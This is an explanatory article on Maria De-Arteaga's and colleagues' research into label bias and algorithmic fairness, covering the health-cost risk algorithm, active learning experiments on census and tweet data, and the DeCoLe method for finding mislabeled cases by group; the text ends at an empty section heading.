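# Maria De-Arteaga on biased labels and algorithmic fairness

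## What label bias is and how it enters data

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes used to train a machine-learning model, where the errors affect social groups to different degrees or in different ways. For example, a model that screens job applicants might learn from a firm's past hiring decisions. If managers wrongly turned down good candidates from one group, the firm's records show those people as unsuitable, and the model learns to repeat the mistake. Researchers have found label bias in health care, criminal justice, hiring and the moderation of online content.

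Maria De-Arteaga studies label bias as part of algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably. She holds a doctorate in machine learning and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. She was an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin before Esade, a business school in Barcelona, appointed her associate professor for the 2025–26 academic year. She wrote her main papers on label bias with two colleagues from Austin, Maytal Saar-Tsechansky and Yunyi Li. De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky supervised Li's doctoral work on label errors.

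Researchers who want a fairer model usually either constrain the model so that its results are more equal between groups, or gather more data. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) point out in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that both approaches treat the label in the data as an unbiased standard of truth, often without saying so. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), they wrote that fairness methods "largely assume that observed labels in training data are correct". If the labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others, a model that harms one group can pass a fairness check that relies on them, or the check can misidentify which group is at a disadvantage. In 2024 the three published an invited article on the subject, "Label Bias: A Pervasive and Invisibilized Problem", in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

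### Labels, targets and fairness measures

A label is the recorded outcome for each case, such as a diagnosis or a moderator's verdict that a post is toxic. Social scientists call it a dependent variable or a response. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, which is why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes labels as the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate.

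The target variable is the quantity that a model's builders choose to predict, such as a patient's medical costs next year. Often they want to know something else, such as how ill the patient will be. This is the construct of interest, written Y*. It may be expensive to measure or impossible to observe, so the builders use a measurable proxy instead. The label in the data is the observed label, written Ỹ. Some studies also collect a more expensive and more trusted label, called a gold standard, to stand for Y*.

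Suppose that each label is either positive or negative. A model's true positive rate is the share of positive cases that it predicts to be positive; for a hiring model, this is the share of suitable applicants whom it recommends. Its false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly predicts to be positive. A group fairness measure compares figures of this sort between groups. With Ŷ for the model's prediction and G for the group, the gap in true positive rates between groups g₁ and g₀ is

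P(Ŷ = Y | G = g₁, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = Y | G = g₀, Y = 1).

A gap of zero meets a standard known as equal opportunity. Other measures compare accuracy or calibration across groups. Scores are calibrated in this sense if people with the same risk score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (2025) deals with calibration under the name "group sufficiency".

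All of these formulas contain a Y, and an auditor has to decide what to use for it. Usually only Ỹ is available, but the same predictions can produce a very different result if Y* is used instead.

### Three kinds of wrong label

Some wrong labels are random errors rather than biased ones. For example, a clerk may occasionally tick the wrong box, with the same chance of error in every case. If several people label each case and the majority decides, most of these errors are removed.

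Other errors depend only on the case's true class. For example, a screening test might miss a fifth of the people who have a disease, equally in every group, and never raise a false alarm. Its labels would lean towards "healthy", but in the same way for every group. Much research on finding wrong labels assumes errors of this pattern. In *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025) trace the assumption to 1988 work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird and call it reasonable for many datasets, but observe that it rules out label bias.

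Label bias in the strict sense is error that depends on both the true class and the group. Crowd workers are more likely to mislabel hate speech as harmless when it targets LGBTQ people, according to research by Aida Davani and colleagues that the 2025 paper cites. The group in this example is the people a post attacks, not the people who wrote it. A group could also be an age bracket or a combination of race and gender. A majority vote offers much less protection against this kind of error, because labellers who share a prejudice will outvote the one who does not.

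### Two definitions that can disagree

The 2022 paper gives a definition in words and a formula. In words, label bias is a systematic mismatch between the construct of interest and the observed label, where the relationship behind the mismatch differs across groups. According to the formula, bias is present if, for some group g₀,

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀),

or in other words if labels are right more often in one group than in the rest.

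Three years later Li and colleagues split the errors into two rates. A group's false negative label rate is P(Ỹ = 0 | Y* = 1, G = g), the share of its truly positive cases that are labeled negative. Its false positive label rate is P(Ỹ = 1 | Y* = 0, G = g), the share of its truly negative cases that are labeled positive. Label bias occurs when at least one of these rates differs between groups.

The two definitions differ, though Li and her co-authors cite their 2022 paper for this second one as though they were the same. A small invented example shows the difference.

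| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 50 | 50 |
| False negative labels | 10 | 0 |
| False positive labels | 0 | 10 |
| Recorded as positive | 40 | 60 |
| Share of labels that are right | 90% | 90% |
| False negative label rate | 20% | 0% |
| False positive label rate | 0% | 20% |

Labels are right 90% of the time in both groups, so there is no label bias by the 2022 formula, but there is a lot by the 2025 definition. If "positive" means "qualified for the job", the labels mark ten qualified people in group A as unqualified and ten unqualified people in group B as qualified.

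Suppose a model reproduces every one of these labels. Measured against the observed labels, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it looks perfectly fair. Measured against people's true qualifications, it recommends 80% of the qualified people and none of the unqualified people in group A, but all of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in group B.

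The 2022 formula can also find label bias where the 2025 definition finds none. Suppose group A is unchanged and a second group of 100 has only 20 truly positive people, with the same false negative label rate of 20% and no false positive labels. Four of the second group's labels are wrong, compared with ten in group A, so labels are right 96% of the time in the second group and 90% in group A. The 2022 formula counts this difference as label bias, even though the errors depend only on the true class and the labelling process treats the two groups identically. The 2025 definition is therefore better. It also fits the 2022 wording, about a relationship that differs across groups, more closely than the 2022 formula does.

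### Where the bias comes from

Li and colleagues distinguish three sources of label bias in the 2022 paper. One is a construct gap, which arises when the label records something other than what the decision maker wants to know. This often happens because an organisation reuses data that it collected for another purpose. For example, American insurance claims are recorded in careful detail because money depends on them, so developers use health-care costs as a proxy for health needs. In other cases, the construct is too complex for a single number to capture. A university that wants to predict which applicants will be successful students may use their grade average, which leaves out other signs of success and may favour some groups.

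With label measurement bias, the label is meant to record the right thing, but the instrument measures it less accurately for some groups. One example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. It tends to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Michael Sjoding and colleagues found in 2020 that the device missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Engineers have worked on models that would use such readings to adjust ventilators automatically, and a model trained on them could adjust a Black patient's ventilator wrongly or too late. Patchy diagnosis has a similar effect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that medical records understate the illnesses of patients who get poor care or cannot easily reach a doctor.

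Human labelling bias comes from the people who assign the labels. Jahna Otterbacher and colleagues measured volunteers' sexist attitudes with a standard questionnaire and asked them about image search results. Those with more sexist attitudes were less likely to notice and report gender bias in the images. Experts can be biased too, and other research has found that the biases of medical staff affect how well they assess and treat pain. Lack of knowledge, like prejudice, can bias labels, for instance when annotators misread a dialect they do not speak.

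The sources of label bias can overlap. A company that wants a model to predict skill may use past promotions as the label. This creates a construct gap because promotion and skill are different things. The label also reflects managers' prejudices, because managers decide who gets promoted. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because they need different fixes. A better oximeter would correct the oxygen readings, but even a perfectly accurate record of promotions would not measure skill.

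### The health-cost case

The best-known example of a construct gap comes from American health care, where Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that is typical of its industry and affects millions of patients. Health systems use its risk scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide extra care to people with complex needs. Places in these programmes are scarce, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, so the score needs to identify the patients who would benefit most, but the algorithm predicted medical costs.

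At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Assuming a fixed number of places, the programmes were admitting about 38 Black patients for every 100 they would have admitted without the bias.

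This happens because a patient who has trouble getting to a doctor runs up smaller bills than an equally sick patient who sees one often. Even a model that predicts future bills perfectly gives the first patient a lower score. So neither a more accurate model nor more cost records would have solved the problem, and an audit that compared the scores with actual costs might have found nothing wrong.

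Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* recounts that the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. Together they changed the target variable to one that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. On one measure, this reduced the bias by more than four-fifths. The reduction is good evidence that the choice of target produced the disparity, since changing the target shrank it. The 46.5% figure refers to what would follow if the disparity disappeared altogether, not to what the new target achieved.

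Need is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the approach assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. But some very sick patients may gain less from extra care than patients who are not as sick. If the relationship between need and benefit differs between groups, a score that tracks need fairly could still be an unfair guide to benefit.

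### Why the data alone cannot reveal it

The cost records were accurate, and they would be unbiased labels for a finance department forecasting next year's spending. The same records became biased labels when health systems used them to decide who needed care. Li and colleagues drew the general conclusion in 2022 that nobody can establish label bias from a dataset alone, because the bias exists only in relation to what the labels are meant to predict.

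Someone who had only each patient's costs and race would have seen lower spending on Black patients, but could not have told whether those patients were healthier or were getting less care. Obermeyer's team could tell because they also had evidence of illness. Li and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the true rate of positive labels often differs between groups, so a difference in the recorded rates does not by itself show bias. For example, some diseases are more common in some populations, and hate speech targets some groups more than others.

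The hardest cases arise when people disagree about Y* itself. Members of a hiring committee may honestly differ on who is qualified, and tasks from radiology to spotting misinformation often have no single gold standard. The same labels may look biased under one view of what "qualified" means and sound under another. The choice between views does not follow from the definitions, so whoever builds the model has to make it and defend it.

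Even when people agree on Y*, evidence of label bias is hard to get. A proper test needs the observed labels, a set of better labels for the same cases, and a record of who belongs to which group. Data with all three is rare because of privacy concerns, fear of liability and the cost of good labels. Li and colleagues later built a detection method that does not need the better labels, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the errors. One is that, in every group, fewer than half of the truly positive cases and fewer than half of the truly negative cases are mislabeled.

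## Collecting more data when the labels are biased

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 men and 100 women, 30 of the men and 10 of the women have positive labels, but another 20 women are truly positive. As in the earlier example of job applicants, a model that perfectly reproduces the labels passes an audit that relies on them. Measured against the truth, it is 100% accurate for men but 80% accurate for women, and it finds only 10 of the 30 positive women.

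A model trained on only a few of these labels would make mistakes about both sexes. With more labels, it would match the records more closely and come closer to missing 20 of the 30 women, while its audit results improved. In 2022, Li and colleagues tested whether real methods of collecting data, including methods designed to make models fairer, have this effect.

### Active learning and five ways to choose

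Labels cost money, because someone has to read a tweet, examine a patient or find out whether a borrower repaid. In active learning, the model chooses which cases people label next. It starts with a handful of labeled cases and a large pool of unlabeled ones. At each step it picks one case or a small batch, a labeler supplies the labels, and the model trains again, until the budget runs out.

The study compared five strategies for picking cases. The baseline was random sampling. Uncertainty sampling, a traditional and widely used method, picks the case whose label the model predicts with the least certainty. It usually measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is highest when the model gives each answer a probability of 50%.

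At every step, adaptive sampling compares the model's performance across groups to find the one it performs worst on. With a set probability it then labels a random case from that group, and otherwise it draws one from the whole pool. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues proposed this approach in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) because many fairness methods equalise groups by making predictions worse for the group the model performs better on. Li and colleagues also tried a variant that picks the most uncertain case from the chosen group or pool instead of a random one.

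Fair active learning comes from Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020), in *Fair Active Learning*. In its simplest version, it gives each candidate case the score

α · H + (1 − α) · (F_now − E[F_after]),

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, F is a chosen measure of unfairness and α sets the balance between the two aims. Nobody knows the label before paying for it, so the algorithm trains a trial model for each possible label and measures how unfair each one is. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the labels that the current model thinks likelier.

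Anahideh and colleagues knew that proxies could be biased, and warned that a model trained on prior arrests as a stand-in for future crimes would be unfair. They proposed paying an expert for a limited number of true labels. The 2022 study examines what happens when the newly collected labels are biased too.

### The income and tweet experiments

The income experiment used the UCI Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census. The label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about a third of the men and a tenth of the women do. When income is a proxy for skill or for contribution to the economy, women's lower wages and unpaid work at home create a construct gap.

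The census does not record Y*, so Li and colleagues simulated it by switching randomly chosen women's labels from negative to positive until women's positive rate matched men's. They trained the models only on the original labels. Each run began with five women and five men and acquired one label at a time, up to a budget of 200. The fairness-aware strategies were meant to narrow the gap in true positive rates between the sexes. The team repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

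The tweet experiment used real labels for both Ỹ and Y*. In earlier research, 170 crowd workers had judged whether 1,471 Twitter posts were offensive, with about ten workers per post. Some of the posts are in African American English, whose speakers have reclaimed certain words that remain offensive when outsiders use them. Annotators who don't know the dialect can therefore produce false positives, whereas the simulated errors in the income data are false negatives.

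For each post, the team took the observed label from whichever of its workers was most biased against African American English. Their gold standard was an older set of labels, each a majority vote of three or more crowd workers who were told to judge the context and not particular words. The models started with ten posts and received ten more in each of 60 rounds. Here the fairness-aware strategies were meant to narrow the gap in false positive rates between the dialects.

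### What the observed labels hid

The observed labels and Y* gave opposite pictures of the same models.

| | Measured against observed labels | Measured against Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Income, accuracy (fair active learning) | Higher for women; gap narrows with more data | Lower for women; gap widens |
| Income, true positive rate (fair active learning) | Higher for women at first, lower after about 80 labels | Lower for women; gap widens |
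| Tweets, accuracy (uncertainty sampling) | Higher for African American English; gap narrows towards zero | Lower for African American English; gap widens |
| Uncertainty sampling compared with the other four strategies, both experiments | Smallest accuracy gap | Largest accuracy gap |

In the income experiment, the measured gap in true positive rates was close to zero at about 80 labels, although the true gap had been growing all along. An auditor following the measured rates would have been tempted to stop there.

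The reversal also matters for any method that identifies the disadvantaged group automatically. As long as men score worse on the observed labels, adaptive sampling keeps selecting men. Fair active learning doesn't specify a disadvantaged group, but it favours cases that should narrow the measured gap, so it can improve predictions for the group that is already ahead. Li and colleagues object to the common practice of treating a gap in either direction as the same problem. The practice is appealing because it requires no knowledge of the history behind the data. But an auditor who knew that history would have known which way to expect the error, since women have long had less access to well-paid work, and earlier research had found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive".

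But identifying the right group would not have been enough, because extra labels for women would have contained the same errors as the existing labels.

The differences between the strategies also have a plausible explanation. A strategy that learns the observed labels efficiently will score well when evaluated against them, but will also reproduce their bias most closely. The size of this effect is less certain. Uncertainty sampling is the least fair strategy "in reality" according to the paper's captions, but the text presents this only as a possibility.

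### How much the set-ups decide

Part of the income result follows from how the team made Y*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes a version of the data in which 31.25% of men and 11.36% of women have positive labels. To equalise these rates, the simulation has to change about 22% of women's negative labels to positive, which affects about 20% of all women. A model that matched the records perfectly would therefore be about 80% accurate for women when measured against Y*, as in the imaginary dataset above.

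But the simulation picks those women at random, so their education, job and working hours don't distinguish them from the other women with negative labels. If a woman looks like a low earner, the chance that she is positive under Y* is only a little over 22%, so "negative" is still the best guess. Even a model trained on Y* would miss most of the added women. The true gap combines the harm done by biased training labels with a loss that no model could have avoided. Running the same strategies on Y* and comparing the results would separate the two.

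The gap can also widen without predictions getting worse for any woman. A model trained on ten labels predicts poorly for everyone. With more labels, its accuracy can improve a great deal for men, whose labels the simulation doesn't change, but it can't rise much above 80% for women.

Accuracy appears higher for women partly because few of them have positive labels. A model that predicted negative for everyone would match the recorded labels for 89% of women but only 69% of men. Measured against Y*, it would be right for about 69% of each group. Some of the reversal in accuracy would therefore appear even with a model that had learned nothing.

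Equal positive rates for men and women are an assumption. Nobody has measured how skill or economic contribution is distributed among the people in the census, and Li and colleagues state that the simulation is not an estimate of either. If that assumption holds, demographic parity would have been a simpler check. It compares the share of each group that a model predicts to be positive, so it needs no labels. In the imaginary dataset, the problem is immediately visible because 30% of men and 10% of women are predicted positive. Anahideh and colleagues used demographic parity as their default measure, but the 2022 study had fair active learning use the gap in true positive rates, which depends on the labels. However, demographic parity would show the same 20-point gap if men and women truly differed.

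The tweet experiment avoids simulation, but its labels are a deliberate worst case. The team chose the most biased workers by comparing them with the gold standard, which guaranteed a large disagreement with it. An organisation with ten labels for each post would normally combine them. The experiment therefore shows that biased labels can mislead in this way, but not how often ordinary crowd labels do. Judging by the scale of the paper's plots, the accuracy gaps between the dialects are also below ten percentage points.

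The gold standard is also a majority vote of crowd workers, who may share a prejudice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be biased and conclude that their results understate the problem. That follows only if the standard's remaining errors are in the same direction as the biased workers' errors.

### When observed labels still give the right answer

According to *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023), Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl showed in 2020 that training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best possible classifier from biased data, under several models of how the bias arises. This seems to contradict the income experiment, where the true gap grew even though the fairness-aware strategies aimed at equal opportunity.

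The difference lies in which positive cases lose their labels. Suppose a group has no false positive labels, and each of its truly positive members has the same chance of being recorded as negative, whatever her other features. The recorded positives are then a random sample of the true positives, so a model that uses only those features finds the same share of both:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Ỹ = 1, G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, G = g).

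The true positive rate measured on biased labels is then correct, apart from chance variation. If this holds for each group, the measured gap in that rate between groups is also correct. The accuracy figures would still be wrong.

The income simulation does not meet this condition. It chooses at random which negative women to relabel, and the paper describes its errors as "independent of other observed variables". But most of the women it relabels look like low earners, so a truly positive woman nearly always has the correct label if she looks like a high earner and the wrong one if she looks like a low earner. The recorded positives are therefore the easy cases, and a model's success with them overstates its success with the other truly positive women.

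Real bias could follow either pattern. If a manager turns down a third of qualified women regardless of their CVs, the measured true positive rate stays accurate, but it is distorted if the manager turns down qualified women with career breaks and the model can see the breaks. Whether a measured gap in true positive rates can be trusted therefore depends on which pattern the errors follow. Li and colleagues call label bias highly context-specific and ask for studies under other assumptions about the errors.

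### Later evidence

Later experiments outside active learning support parts of the result. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* treats recorded income in the Adult data as the truth, the reverse of the 2022 study, and adds errors to the training labels. Removing every woman from the training data raised the gap in true positive rates between the sexes from 8 to 21 percentage points. Keeping all the women but marking a fifth of the positive ones as negative also raised it to 21 points. The effect was strongest in datasets where a person's group could be inferred from other features. In data on reoffending and on employment, even flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group made no significant difference.

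The same researchers asked whether a group with biased labels might fare better if it were left out of the training data. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were flipped, leaving it out reduced the gap in six of eight tests, but by more than a standard deviation in only one. This is weak support for leaving the group out, though it does count against assuming that adding it must help.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found measurement error in the opposite direction in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. They trained models to outline breast tumours on MRI scans and scored the outlines from 0 to 1 by their overlap with reference outlines. The gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.040 when measured against experts' outlines. For the same model, it was 0.056 when measured against machine-made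 outlines, which were less accurate for younger patients. The flawed labels therefore exaggerated the disparity, though they correctly showed younger patients to be worst off. When a model was trained on the machine-made outlines, its gap measured against the experts' outlines grew to 0.066. These results support the 2022 study's finding that biased labels distort an audit and can make a model less fair, but the distortion doesn't always hide or reverse the disparity.

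Li and colleagues want data to be collected with active learning methods that account for label bias, and in the meantime they advise practitioners to examine how their labels came about. Newer methods are still tested on recorded income. *FairBED* (2026), for example, uses census data to evaluate a fairness-aware way of choosing cases, with income above $50,000 as the target and sex as the group. An employer cannot learn from that test whether the method would work for predicting skill. In medical imaging, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies a "crucial unmet need" for ways to reduce label bias when the true labels are unknown.

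## Finding wrong labels group by group

An organisation that suspects its labels are biased can rarely afford to have experts check all of them, so it needs to know which ones to check first. Decoupled confident learning, or DeCoLe, picks out suspect labels without a gold standard, using only each case's features, recorded label and group. Li and colleagues introduced DeCoLe at a machine-learning workshop in 2023, and in 2025 they added proofs and larger tests.

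DeCoLe adapts confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021. If a model trained on thousands of labeled posts gives a high probability of hate speech to a post labeled "harmless", the label may well be wrong. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* divides confident learning into three steps: estimate the label errors, remove the suspect cases and train a new model on the rest. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a case's true class, so it uses one model and one pair of thresholds for everyone. DeCoLe lets that chance depend on the group as well.

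### How DeCoLe works

The analyst first trains a separate model for each group on the recorded labels. To get a probability for every case, the analyst splits the group's data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorise a wrong label and reproduce it. The resulting p̂(x) is the estimated probability that a case with features x has a positive *recorded* label, which is not the same as the probability that it is truly positive.

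Each group g then gets two thresholds:

LB_g = the average of p̂(x) over the group's cases with Ỹ = 1

UB_g = the average of p̂(x) over the group's cases with Ỹ = 0

LB ("lower bound") is the lowest probability at which DeCoLe treats a case as confidently positive, and UB ("upper bound") is the highest probability at which it treats a case as confidently negative. Despite the names, LB is normally the larger number.

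Finally, DeCoLe flags a negative label if p̂(x) is at or above LB, and a positive label if p̂(x) is at or below UB. It keeps all other labels.

The thresholds adapt to each group's errors. If annotators miss many of a group's positive cases, the group's model generally gives positive cases lower probabilities, but LB falls too. A probability of 0.60 can therefore count as confidently positive in one group but not in another.

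### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative cases. Group A's label errors are mostly false negatives, and group B's are mostly false positives. The example assumes that each model's probabilities exactly match how often a case of that kind gets a positive label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative labels | 40 | 5 |
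| False positive labels | 5 | 20 |
| p̂ for truly positive cases | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| p̂ for truly negative cases | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| LB | 0.558 | 0.820 |
| UB | 0.213 | 0.244 |
| Wrong labels caught with the group's own thresholds | 45 of 45 | 25 of 25 |
| Wrong labels caught with pooled thresholds | 5 of 45 | 25 of 25 |

Group A has 65 positive labels, 60 correct and 5 wrong. Its LB is therefore (60 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05) / 65, or 0.558. The 40 false negatives have a probability of 0.60, which is above this threshold, so DeCoLe flags them all. It also flags the five false positives, because their probability of 0.05 is below UB. It flags no correct labels.

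Averaging over both groups instead gives an LB of 0.725 and a UB of 0.225. Group B's positive cases raise LB above 0.60, so the method misses all 40 of group A's false negatives. The probabilities are the same as before, so the thresholds alone cause the failure. Including group membership as an input to a single model would not be enough to prevent it.

The flags also give an estimate of the bias. DeCoLe treats 100 of group A's cases as confidently positive, and 40 of those have negative labels, which implies a false negative label rate of 40%. The same calculation gives 5% for group B.

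An organisation can drop the flagged cases or have someone relabel them. Before any cleaning, 32.5% of group A's labels and 57.5% of group B's are positive, although the true share is 50% in both. Dropping the flagged cases changes these shares to 39% and 54%. Every remaining label is right, but group A has lost 40 of its positive cases, so positives still appear less common there than in group B. Correct relabelling would bring both groups to 50%, but it costs more and requires a better source of labels than the original.

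### What the proofs assume

In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues prove two theorems about when DeCoLe, given enough data, finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones. Both require error rates below one half. One also assumes ideal probabilities, as in the worked example, where every truly positive case in group A gets 0.60 and every truly negative case gets 0.05. Each threshold is then a weighted average of those two numbers and lies between them, so cases above it are truly positive and those below it are truly negative.

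This argument works under a weaker condition than the theorem states. It requires only that truly positive cases receive positive labels more often than truly negative cases do, so the two error rates must add up to less than 100%. A group with 60% false negative labels and 10% false positive labels would still meet this condition. If the rates add up to more than 100%, DeCoLe flags every correct label and keeps every wrong one, and the user could not detect this from the recorded labels.

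The other theorem lets the model's probabilities vary from case to case, but not by much. In the worked example, group A's positive cases have an ideal probability of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.558, so their probabilities may vary by at most 0.042 in either direction, apart from a shift that affects the whole group equally. The theorem comes close to assuming its result, because it only covers errors too small to move a case across the threshold. Real models' probabilities vary more widely, since a post with an obvious slur is easier to recognise than a sarcastic one.

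### Errors that the model learns

A more serious problem arises when annotators consistently misjudge a recognisable kind of case. In the offensive-tweet data, for example, some annotators may have marked nearly every post with a certain reclaimed word as offensive. A model trained on African American English posts would then learn to give posts with that word a high probability of being offensive. Because this prediction matches the wrong labels, DeCoLe would not flag them. If one annotator who knew the dialect had correctly marked such a post as harmless, DeCoLe would probably flag that correct label as an error.

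DeCoLe can therefore detect errors that look out of place among similar cases in the same group, but not errors that most of those cases share. If a language model wrote the labels and misread one kind of post every time, DeCoLe would miss those errors. It may also miss construct gaps such as the one in health costs. If the data show which patients live far from a doctor, a model will predict their small bills correctly, so DeCoLe will not flag them.

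Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only errors that depend on true class and group, and that other features may matter in practice. They note that other features probably matter for hate speech too, where DeCoLe still did better than its competitors. That is evidence that the method tolerates some departure from its assumptions, but an average over all wrong labels does not show whether it found the consistent ones. To look for consistent errors that DeCoLe missed, an organisation would have to ask experts to relabel a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

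Training the models separately can even make such errors harder to find. Suppose a manager turns down nearly all qualified women with career breaks but accepts similar men. A model trained only on women learns to predict rejection after a career break. A model trained on both sexes, with enough men who had taken breaks, might predict acceptance, which would flag the women's labels as suspect. Separate models are most useful when the features mean different things in different groups, because otherwise separation throws away a useful comparison.

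### The simulation

Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with two features each and put 30% of them in a minority group. They made most label errors false negatives in the minority and false positives in the majority, and set the less common error in each group at 5%. They compared DeCoLe with ordinary confident learning, random selection and co-teaching, a technique in which two models train each other on the cases whose labels they fit most easily. They counted the cases that co-teaching discarded as the ones it flagged as mislabeled.

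The table gives the share of wrong labels that DeCoLe and confident learning (CL) found. Co-teaching did about as well as confident learning.

| False negatives in minority / false positives in majority | Minority: DeCoLe | Minority: CL | Majority: DeCoLe | Majority: CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% | 69.6% | 26.5% | 73.2% | 66.6% |
| 30% / 20% | 69.1% | 33.6% | 70.3% | 59.4% |
| 40% / 10% | 81.7% | 22.0% | 76.2% | 71.9% |

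The last row has the most striking contrast, but its figures do not fit the stated error rates. The results for random selection imply that about 37% of the minority's labels were wrong. If there were as many truly positive cases as truly negative ones, as the other rows suggest, the stated rates would make only 22.5% of the labels wrong. The first two rows are safer to rely on because they are consistent with their stated rates.

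Even there, DeCoLe missed about three in ten wrong labels. The simulated errors depended only on group and true class, as the theory requires, so the misses must come from the models' probabilities. Whenever those probabilities are spread out, some truly positive cases will fall below a threshold set at an average.

The simulation's design also favours separate models. The first feature distinguishes positive from negative cases in the minority, while mainly the second does so in the majority. The minority's positive cases also lie close to the majority's negative ones. All the methods used logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, and no single line suits both groups. The majority largely determines the position of a shared model's line, so the model tends to predict "negative" for the minority's positive cases, which matches their false negative labels.

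Ordinary confident learning could therefore do harm. In a similar simulation that Li and colleagues ran for the 2023 paper, it removed many of the minority's correct positive labels. Afterwards, the minority's false negative label rate was higher than if the method had deleted cases at random.

These results do not show how much of DeCoLe's lead comes from group-specific thresholds and how much from group-specific models. A single model flexible enough to learn both patterns might have come much closer to DeCoLe. Two other sets of runs in the 2025 paper suggest that much of the lead comes from the models. When the groups were the same size, with 30% false negatives in one and 10% false positives in the other, the share of the disadvantaged group's wrong labels that confident learning found rose from 26.5% to 40.3%, while DeCoLe's share rose only slightly, to 72.1%. When both groups had the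 same error rate, DeCoLe still found about 70% of the minority's wrong labels, while confident learning found about 40%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the two groups also had the same type of error in those runs. If they did, the data contained no label bias, so DeCoLe's lead could not have come from correcting it.

### The hate speech test

For a test on real labels, Li and colleagues used a dataset that Chris Kennedy and colleagues published in 2020. Annotators had answered a single question about whether each post was hate speech, and Li's team used this answer as the observed label. The annotators had also rated the posts on eight dimensions, such as whether a post humiliates people or incites violence. Kennedy's team combined those ratings into one score with Rasch measurement, a statistical method common in educational testing, and excluded inconsistent raters. Li's team used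 the result as its gold standard.

Asking about specific features of a post leaves less room for each annotator's own idea of hate speech. Kennedy's team found the measure reliable, but like the gold standard for the tweets, it may still reflect prejudices that most raters share.

The 2025 paper reports separate tests for posts about people's sexuality, race and gender, with four, three and two groups respectively. For each, the team turned the posts into lists of 768 numbers with a language model called DistilBERT, trained neural networks on them and repeated the process on five random splits of the data. They compared the methods on four measures:

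- the share of all wrong labels found
- the share of the unflagged labels that were right
- the share found of the errors that cause the bias, here hateful posts labeled harmless
- the share of the unflagged "harmless" labels that were right

DeCoLe led on all four measures for every group except posts about men, where it came second on the two overall measures. The exception is small, but it contradicts the paper's claim that DeCoLe improves detection "across all groups without compromising performance for any". It may have arisen because splitting the data leaves each model with fewer posts to learn from. The results appear only as plots, so the size of DeCoLe's lead is hard to state precisely.

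None of the four measures shows what share of the flags are correct. A method can score better on all four by flagging more labels, because it then finds more errors and keeps only the labels it rates most likely to be correct. An organisation that pays experts to review flags also needs to know how many reviews will be wasted, and one that drops flagged cases needs to know how much good data it will lose.

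The published simulation figures give a rough estimate of how many of DeCoLe's flags are right. At 30% false negatives, about 175 of every 1,000 minority labels are wrong, and DeCoLe finds about 122 of them. The 53 it misses make up about 6% of the labels it keeps, so it must keep nearly 880 and flag roughly 120. Almost all the flags would then be right, although this estimate is very sensitive to rounding in the published figures. The simulated classes are also much easier to tell apart than hateful and harmless posts.

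The 2023 paper measures the accuracy of flags on real posts. Li and colleagues used the same dataset, with posts about young adults and seniors as the two groups and random forests, which combine many decision trees, as the models. DeCoLe found significantly more of the wrong labels than confident learning did, and a similar share of its flags were right. It must therefore also have flagged more correct labels, roughly in proportion. This suits an organisation that can review the extra flags, because it finds more errors while reviewing about the same number of flags per error. In both groups, removing the posts DeCoLe flagged also left fewer hateful posts labeled harmless than removing those confident learning flagged.

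All the evidence on real labels comes from this one dataset. DeCoLe also requires data on group membership, which many organisations do not collect or may not be allowed to use. Each group has to be large enough to support its own model, and the 2025 test left out any group with fewer than 3,000 posts. Merging small groups would provide enough data but bring back the problem of shared thresholds. Small groups may also be the ones whose posts annotators understand least.

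### Other ways to correct for biased labels

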